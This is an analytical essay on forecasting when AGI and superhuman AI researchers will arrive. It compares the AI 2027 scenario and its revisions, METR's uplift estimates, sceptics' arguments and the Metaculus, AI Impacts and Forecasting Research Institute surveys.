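A sceptic who thinks AI barely helps programmers today but accepts the doubling time would therefore delay the forecast by only two years. The doubling time rests mainly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, about seven months later, 4. The surveys are hard to compare because one figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the other is a geometric mean. People also judge their own speed badly, as METR's 2025 trial showed. The AI Futures Project replies that a bias would have to grow over time to distort the doubling time. That could happen if staff became more enthusiastic as the tools improved.

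### Benchmarks and gaps

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that made the group well known, relied partly on a different method. In the scenario, AI agents automate AI research during 2027. AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence, far beyond any person's ability, by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*. The team's forecasts gave 2027 as the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (episode 50, 2026) that the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

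The "benchmarks and gaps" method starts from the objection that a benchmark is easier than a job. Forecasters estimate when AI will saturate a benchmark of research programming, list what a real programmer does that the benchmark leaves out, and add time for each item. With invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

1. AI saturates the benchmark in January 2027.
2. Learning to work in very large programs takes 4 more months.
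3. Working without automatic feedback takes 8 months.
4. Managing several connected projects takes 3 months.
5. Becoming fast and cheap enough takes 9 months.
6. The gaps add up to 24 months, so the superhuman coder arrives in January 2029.
7. If AI tools make research 1.5 times as fast throughout, the 24 months shrink to 16, and the date becomes May 2028.

The method usefully makes forecasters say what they think is missing. However, nobody has measured how long the gaps will take to close, and people using the same list can give very different answers. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. If each gap in the example took three times as long, the date without faster research would be January 2033.

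Adding up the gaps can also make the forecast too late if AI closes several at once or starts closing them before it saturates the benchmark, and too early if the list leaves something out. Lifland worried about omissions, so his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the team's model gave December 2028. In August 2026, he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

Later tests support the idea that gaps in capability remain after a model saturates benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra has saturated several benchmarks, but none of its work in Epoch AI's tests met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. These results can't show whether the remaining gaps will take months or years to close.

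### Grading *AI 2027* against events

Because *AI 2027* made dated predictions, its authors could compare it with what happened. They changed their forecasts in both directions over the year:

| Date | Forecast | Progress compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Autonomous coding in the early 2030s | Somewhat slower |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | About 65% as fast |
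| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | 70–90% as fast |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | AI-driven speed-up five months ahead |

The January row comes from HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. The HotNews.ro article also quotes Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, who said many people had lengthened their timelines as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

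The percentages combine many predictions and depend on which ones the authors include. In August, the group counted its prediction about public attention to AI as its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen showed no increase. It also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026. Uplift lagged far behind the other measures. The group calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it continued at 60%.

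#### The November revision

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of research inside Anthropic. According to The Random Archivist's *2027*, METR estimated that the company's measured capabilities were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers thought AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. The acceleration added 0.9 to the original pace, and 80% of that is 0.72, which also gives a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it roughly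 as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The revision depends heavily on one report about one company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's wider range of plausible values as 1.3 to 3. At the low end, AI's contribution would be 1 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 1.24, within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic had the analysis of bottlenecks removed from the public version.

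The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. Naam points out that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If so, progress could slow when spending stops growing so quickly.

Several simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, limited to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. This rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use the same company's data or its staff's opinions. In August, Kokotajlo was more confident because three methods gave similar dates, but the group moved its forecast forward three months later.

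Other people moved in the same direction, though not always as far. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

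### Why robots might not matter

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion pay little attention to housework, for a reason that does not depend on any particular date:

1. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers.
2. AI that does this research better than people will make AI progress much faster.
3. Faster progress will solve the remaining problems, including robotics.
4. A robot's failure at laundry today is therefore poor evidence about when AGI will arrive.

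AI already does a growing share of this research. The Random Archivist reports that Claude led under 1% of measured research tasks at Anthropic in February 2026 and 26% in August. In a separate test, GPT-6.2 Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut training time by an average of 43%. That test used short experiments on one type of chip, and a computer could measure the result.

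Choosing which experiments are worth running is harder to automate. Forecasters call this research taste, and the evidence about it is mixed. On TasteVal, a benchmark of experimental judgement, AI's performance had recently doubled about every three months when measured by the computing that experiments needed, but only every 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his expected date for full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI by itself) from 2028 to 2027 after new results on creativity and judgement. But when models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

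The third step is weaker than the first two. A superhuman researcher could invent better learning methods and robot hands, but somebody would still have to build the hands and try them on real dishes. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out the automation of hardware research. In August, the group changed the model to include the time needed to train a new system after each improvement, which made very fast progress less likely in the model.

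The argument also depends on why robots fail. If they lack only good hands and recordings of movement, their failures don't affect AI research. If they fail because AI learns poorly from a few examples, the same weakness could hold back an AI system doing research when it has to interpret an unexpected result. Even if the argument succeeds, it would show only that AGI in the cognitive sense is near. Gary Marcus's definition, which includes cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, would still require a capable robot.

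### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for decades

In spring 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked together at Epoch AI, argued that full automation was probably decades away. They gave three reasons. First, replacing workers throughout the economy requires many abilities that AI lacks, not just better reasoning. Second, past AI systems gained major new abilities only with enormous increases in computing power, and companies can't afford to keep increasing it at the same rate for long. Third, AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so millions of automated researchers sharing the same chips would speed up progress by far less than a million times.

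Supporters of short timelines reply that better researchers would waste fewer experiments. METR's findings at Anthropic somewhat support their view, since progress there sped up without an obvious bottleneck. But if Imas and Garicano are right that spending explains much of the speedup, the speedup also fits Erdil and Besiroglu's view that progress depends on computing power.

Erdil's current median is 2040, which is earlier than a multi-decade forecast made in 2025 would suggest, and he no longer thinks a much earlier date is very unlikely. Patel had expected a debate, but his guests agreed on a good deal. Both thought a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 was already high enough for governments to need a plan.

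### Benchmarks chosen to be solvable

Some sceptics think that forecasters rely on the wrong evidence altogether. They argue as follows:

1. Designers choose benchmark tasks that AI can nearly do, because a test on which every model scores zero for years attracts little interest.
2. They also favour tasks that a computer can mark.
3. Fast progress on benchmarks therefore tells us little about the rest of human work.
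4. Usefulness is a better test, and AI has not replaced many workers or raised most companies' profits.
5. AGI is therefore not close.

Am I Stronger Yet's *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* made a similar complaint in early 2025 but did not conclude that AGI was far away. Its examples of hard tasks include planning a child's summer. A parent has to learn what the child wants, check hundreds of details such as camp dates and age limits, and agree on a schedule with other families, some of whom reply late. No benchmark at the time tested all of this.

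The premises about test design are largely right, but part of the objection doesn't apply to the newer tests. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, partly because of better test conditions. Anyone who rejected exams as evidence and asked for paid work instead should therefore have shortened their timeline during 2026.

Usefulness is also an imperfect test of AI's ability, because it can lag far behind ability while people still have to check the results and companies reorganise their work. So low profits are better evidence that AI had not transformed the economy by 2026 than that it can't do so by 2030.

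Even so, a model can become more capable without becoming more useful. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in several ways that mattered to users, and he kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's impression, but it shows why users and benchmark designers can disagree about how fast AI is improving.

Am I Stronger Yet opens with a joke by Jack Morris that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it can reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. A mathematician objected in a comment that proving the hypothesis would take the same judgement, memory and insight that the essay said AI lacked. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved it. Either AI now has more of those abilities than the essay suggested, or it can sometimes solve a great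 problem without them, in which case it might still be unable to plan the trip reliably.

### Reliability and learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, gave a different reason for a longer timeline in October 2025. FutureSearch reports that when Patel asked what was holding back coding agents, Karpathy replied, "Actually making it work." He thought useful agents would take about a decade. He argued from self-driving cars that each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. A demonstration that works nine times out of ten may therefore represent only a small part of the work needed for a dependable product.

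The reply is that not all work needs several nines of reliability. A programmer can discard a bad result if the tests catch it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years or even decades, if the results were easy to check and the tasks needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicted that AI would manage only tasks that take people hours or days. This is compatible with Karpathy's point, but it implies AI could transform some kinds of programming long before it became dependable in general.

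Patel stressed that models also lack the ability to learn on the job. A new support worker may be slow in the first week, but after six months knows the common faults, which colleague to ask and which customers need care. A model that starts each task with the same fixed training can read notes about earlier tasks, but notes leave out much of what a person learns through practice. The AI specialists consulted for Am I Stronger Yet in 2025 broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the biggest barriers, and expected that overcoming them would require major changes in how engineers build AI systems.

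In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. These views are consistent if AI can speed up AI research without learning like an employee, and the faster research then produces the missing ability. The lack of continual learning is therefore an argument for a long timeline only if AI can't help to solve it.

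### Slow progress on real tasks

Marcus and Naam both base their arguments on recent data, not on an ability that AI lacks. Marcus, who has called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, objects that METR's graph is weak evidence about dependable work because it shows the length of tasks at which models succeed 50% of the time. But the length at which they succeed 80% of the time has also grown quickly on the same tasks.

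Naam points out that agents inside OpenAI and Google reached 80% reliability only on very short tasks. He estimates that *AI 2027* had predicted tasks over 100 times longer. He accepts that a fixed gap would not matter much if task lengths kept doubling, because a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. More importantly, he claims that reliability on real tasks is growing much more slowly than forecasters expected.

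Increasing the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, agents will reach 80% reliability on a day's work in about 20 months. But OpenAI's figures for March and October 2026 suggest that its 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, which is a doubling every 23 months. At that rate, the same improvement would take more than nine years. The slower rate is based on two uncertain estimates, so it gives some reason to doubt the faster rate but is not a good forecast itself.

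Naam's data and METR's findings at Anthropic can both be correct. An agent that fails a third of its tasks can still speed up a researcher who notices the failures and tries again. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to work without that person, so its arrival depends on both the reliability Naam measured and the speedup METR found.

### How much should a failed load of laundry change a forecast?

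People often disagree about a piece of evidence because they disagree about how likely it was under each theory. Bayes' rule, a formula for changing beliefs in response to evidence, makes this explicit:

new odds of a long timeline = old odds × (chance of the evidence if timelines are long / chance if they are short)

Suppose that two people start with even odds between a short and a long timeline, and then learn that robots still can't do laundry reliably in ordinary homes. Ana thinks that AI will automate research long before robots are any good, so she expected the failure almost regardless. Ben thinks that if AGI were near, robots would probably be doing laundry by now. The numbers are invented:

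| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if timelines are short | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Chance of failure if timelines are long | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Belief in a long timeline after a failure | 54% | 75% |
| Belief in a long timeline if robots had succeeded | 20% | 12.5% |

Ana gives a long timeline a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, and Ben gives it 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30), or 75%. Both accept the same fact and calculate correctly. More videos of robots dropping shirts won't make them agree, because they disagree about whether a short timeline requires good robots. The last row shows that a success would have changed Ana's mind much more than the failure did.

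Counting related results as separate evidence can make either side overconfident. If Ben treated failures with laundry, dishes, beds, cooking and rubbish as five independent pieces of evidence, each as informative as the first, his belief in a long timeline would rise to 99.6%. But if a lack of data about touch causes all five, he has learned little more from the last four. Optimists make the same mistake when they count success on five benchmarks as five separate signs of AGI, since a strong general factor means models that do well on one tend to do well on the others.

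The actual forecasters seem to find laundry even less informative than Ana does. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027, yet his median for full automation is 2040. A laundry robot would therefore do little to shorten his timeline, and Kokotajlo's doesn't depend on one. Both timelines should change more in response to evidence about whether AI research keeps accelerating and whether agents become reliable without supervision.

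### Which side has predicted better

Sceptics have repeatedly chosen tests that AI passed soon afterwards. In spring 2025, some cited scores of under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that models lacked general intelligence, but in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%. Later in 2025, sceptics suggested two more tests they expected language models to fail: making a new scientific or theoretical discovery, and playing an unfamiliar video game. Models have since produced new mathematical proofs, and GPT-6 Astra, with its provider's adapter, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games. Some of these sceptics underestimated the speed of progress but did not change their standard, because they had said in advance that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would not show AGI.

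Optimists have more often been wrong about jobs and machines. The million robotaxis that Elon Musk predicted for 2020 did not appear that year. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still needed them in 2021 and long afterwards. In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produced. That October, the best agent completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. Musk also expected several thousand of Tesla's humanoid robots to be doing useful work by the end of 2025, but this did not happen.

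Some predictions don't fit this division. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI up to 2026 that Astral Codex Ten considers largely right. He expected AI to master the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and he was too worried about AI propaganda. Holson expected his household challenges to last much longer than they did. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that AI able to match Nobel laureates across many fields and do everything a person can would arrive in 2026 or 2027. That forecast has a year left.

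These examples are a biased sample, because people remember striking mistakes and quote the other side's more often than their own. With that limitation, they suggest trusting forecasts that AI will soon pass a test with clear marking more than forecasts that a machine will soon take over a whole job. AI research falls between the two, because a computer can time a training run, but deciding which run is worth doing takes judgement.

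## Expert surveys and forecasting questions

A list of well-known predictions leaves out forgotten ones. Surveys and forecasting websites avoid this problem by asking hundreds or thousands of people the same question and recording every answer. Even so, the median dates published in autumn 2026 for something like AGI ranged from September 2027 to 2098, partly because the questions described different achievements.

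### Two AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), had an earlier title. Under that title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* gives four criteria, which a single system must meet:

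- It reliably passes a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader knows what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams.
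- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The easier question describes its tasks as ones that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. The harder question asks about the "first general AI system", and its tasks need only be ones that some people can complete. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the harder question on the prediction market Manifold, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, in which the judges must ask difficult questions. The system must also do well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and control a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions.

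| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The last column reflects more than the extra time that forecasters think robots need. The harder question also has a tougher Turing test and two other requirements, and the easier one has obstacles of its own. A language model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which would disqualify it even if it answered every SAT question correctly. Somebody also has to run the Atari test or credibly state that a system would pass it. To isolate the robot's effect, Metaculus could randomly choose half of a group of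 forecasters and show them the harder question without the model car requirement.

The two dates have sometimes moved in opposite directions. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median for the easier question moved ten months later, while the median for the harder one moved eight months earlier. If forecasters had generally changed their minds about the speed of AI progress, both dates would have moved the same way.

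Doubts about what counts as success also affect the forecasts. In October 2026, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. The question resolves to the day a qualifying system was first publicly described, so forecasters were giving about a 25% chance that a system announced by 23 September would turn out to qualify. Some forecasts may also be out of date. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) still showed a 6.3% chance that AI would not reach the required standard on MMLU until after 2039, although leading models were already scoring above 90% on the much harder GPQA Diamond.

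The choice of physical task matters too. In October 2024, forecasters answering Matthew_Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* gave a 27% chance that AI could cook in an arbitrary kitchen before 2030. Two months later, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the first general AI system would arrive by 2027 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2031, which suggests roughly 40% before 2030. Forecasters apparently thought that cooking in any kitchen was harder than assembling a model car and meeting the general AI question's other criteria, although different people may have answered the two questions.

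On a third question, the median Metaculus answer in October 2026 was that superintelligent AI would follow weakly general AI by 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, oddly ten months before the median date for a system that can assemble the model car. Medians from different groups don't have to be consistent, and a superintelligence might exist before anybody tested it on a model car. But the result is a reason not to treat the harder question as a forecast of when AI will become powerful.

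### Tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in major AI conferences and journals since 2016. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

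| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from the median answer of 100 years in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts published the survey in that row in September 2026, but its newest dates reflect what researchers thought before GPT-5 or ARC-AGI-3 existed.

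The dates in the last two columns contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can take over every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in the latest survey it is 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large, though they think definitions and wording contribute.

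One possible reason is that "task" makes respondents think of something short with clear instructions, such as translating a page, while "occupation" makes them think of everything that a nurse, for example, does in a week, including calming relatives and noticing that a patient looks worse. Some respondents may also consider whether patients would accept a machine, although the question is only about whether machines could do the work.

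Changing the definition of human-level AI can have little effect on forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey carried out in 2019, asked when machines would collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. This is easier than doing every task, but the answer was 2060, about the same as in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. Respondents may pay more attention to the general idea of human-level AI than to its exact definition.

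#### From answers to a single date

According to Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, which don't always include a date for 50%. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement.

Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 1% chance within 20 years and a 10% chance within 50. When does the chance reach 50%?

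- On an S-shaped curve through both answers, it takes about 78 years.
- If the chance is the same every year and reaches 10% after 50 years, it takes about 329 years. This curve gives 4% rather than 1% at 20 years, so it fits the first answer less well.

The researcher gave no estimates beyond the first 50 years, so the analyst's choice of curve determines the date. Dates such as 2098 and 2164 are especially sensitive to this choice because they are so far away. The order of the two milestones is more reliable than the number of years between them.

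### Which forecasts have come due

AI Impacts also asks about narrower milestones, and some of the 2016 forecasts can now be checked. Each date in the table is 2016 plus the median number of years given in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

| Milestone | Expected in | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | About 2022 | Not met, mainly because robots are slow |
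| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | About 2024 | Probably not met |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | About 2026 | Met |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and choose which theorems to prove | About 2060 | Partly met |

The researchers expected AI to do laundry almost 40 years before mathematical research. Instead, AI produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, some with computer-checked proofs, while Figure's robot took up to three minutes to fold a towel. The mathematics milestone is only partly met because people chose most of the problems and many of the proofs still need checking. Furniture assembly, the task closest to building with LEGO in Epoch AI's review of robots, was at the earliest research stage in February 2026.

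The survey's respondents misjudged which kind of work machines would do first. They expected a household chore to be much easier for machines than advanced mathematics, although Moravec had described his paradox almost thirty years earlier. Their estimate for essays was reasonable, so they were not too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything.

Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to drive a truck by 2027 and write a bestseller by 2049. By 2023, researchers had moved the bestseller up to slightly before 2030 and pushed truck driving back to the 2030s, as Felton (2024) reports in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*.

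Respondents to the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also gave at least a 50% chance to each of two developments by 2028: AI building a payment website from scratch, and AI downloading and fine-tuning a language model by itself. AI agents were already rewriting the training code for small language models in 2026, so the second forecast looks too cautious, if anything. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, that won't show the forecast was wrong, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

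The overall median date for HLMI has also moved mostly in one direction, and was 19 years earlier at the end of 2024 than in 2016. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, around the time of ChatGPT's release. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should not be able to predict which way they will revise their dates. One large shift after a surprise is consistent with this, but repeated shifts towards earlier dates suggest that the original forecasts were too late.

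### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same experts repeatedly. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI wouldn't need to fold laundry to meet this definition, but one that outperformed top lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it weren't also better than a 90th-percentile teacher.

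In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The condition matters:

chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional 50% date is later. This estimate is approximate because the median answers to two questions don't necessarily combine exactly.

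The panel's date is about twenty years later than Metaculus's date for the first general AI system, even though only the Metaculus question requires a robot. Beating the top tenth of professionals in every office occupation may be much harder than passing three tests and assembling one model car. The experts also answered several months before Metaculus's October forecast. In that time, GPT-6 Astra appeared and the Metaculus median shifted to a date more than two years earlier.

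#### Predicting what the panel will say

The institute often asks panellists to predict the panel's later judgement, because nobody can directly measure whether AGI exists. These answers are easy to misread. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes a correction to the institute's report, which had presented a result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would say the state of AI in 2030 was closest to the "rapid" scenario.

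Someone certain that 23 of 100 panellists will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, and so would someone who sees a 23% chance that all 100 will choose it and a 77% chance that none will. After a critic pointed out the problem, the institute reworded the result to match the question.

#### How the panel's forecasts compare with results

The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Mathematics may be an example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025, one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. By November 2026, there were claimed AI solutions to two of these problems, the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. If either solution is correct, AI solved a Millennium Prize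 Problem about 14 years before the deadline and the first group made the better forecast, though one result can't show that this group is better at forecasting in general.

Experts' underestimates of benchmark scores don't prove that their 2050 forecast is too late. Models can saturate tests and still fall short at real work, so an expert could underestimate test scores but be right that the last few office occupations will take decades to automate.

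### Who answers

The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. When Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and US adults the same questions for *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

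Anthropic's staff see new models early, but people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the staff benefit if it succeeds. The question about respondents' own work also covers somewhat different tasks for the two groups, because Anthropic's staff work mainly on computers while many other people cook, drive or care for patients.

The AI Impacts sample could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio reports the opposite concern, that the 2024 survey probably included too few people from leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and the views of the rest are unknown.

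A survey with a less demanding definition gave much earlier dates. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such AI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Yet 52.4% also said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of this small sample must have held that view without expecting a long wait.

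### What surveys add to direct tests

Tests measure what existing systems do, while surveys can also cover systems that don't exist yet and obstacles that no benchmark measures. Surveys also show how much experts disagree. Even if the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 2042, many researchers may expect it much sooner and many others much later.

However, surveys are not independent evidence about current ability, because respondents read about the same benchmark scores as everyone else. Someone who shortens a timeline because of METR's graph, and then again because experts have become more optimistic, may count the graph twice. Giving the systems the tasks in the definition of AGI is a better way to check whether it exists than relying on the 22.3% of researchers who say it does.

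Forecasts about specific tasks are the most useful for judging forecasters, because these forecasts can be checked within a few years. But past errors don't suggest a simple correction. Moving every date earlier would have improved the 2016 forecast for mathematics but worsened the one for laundry.
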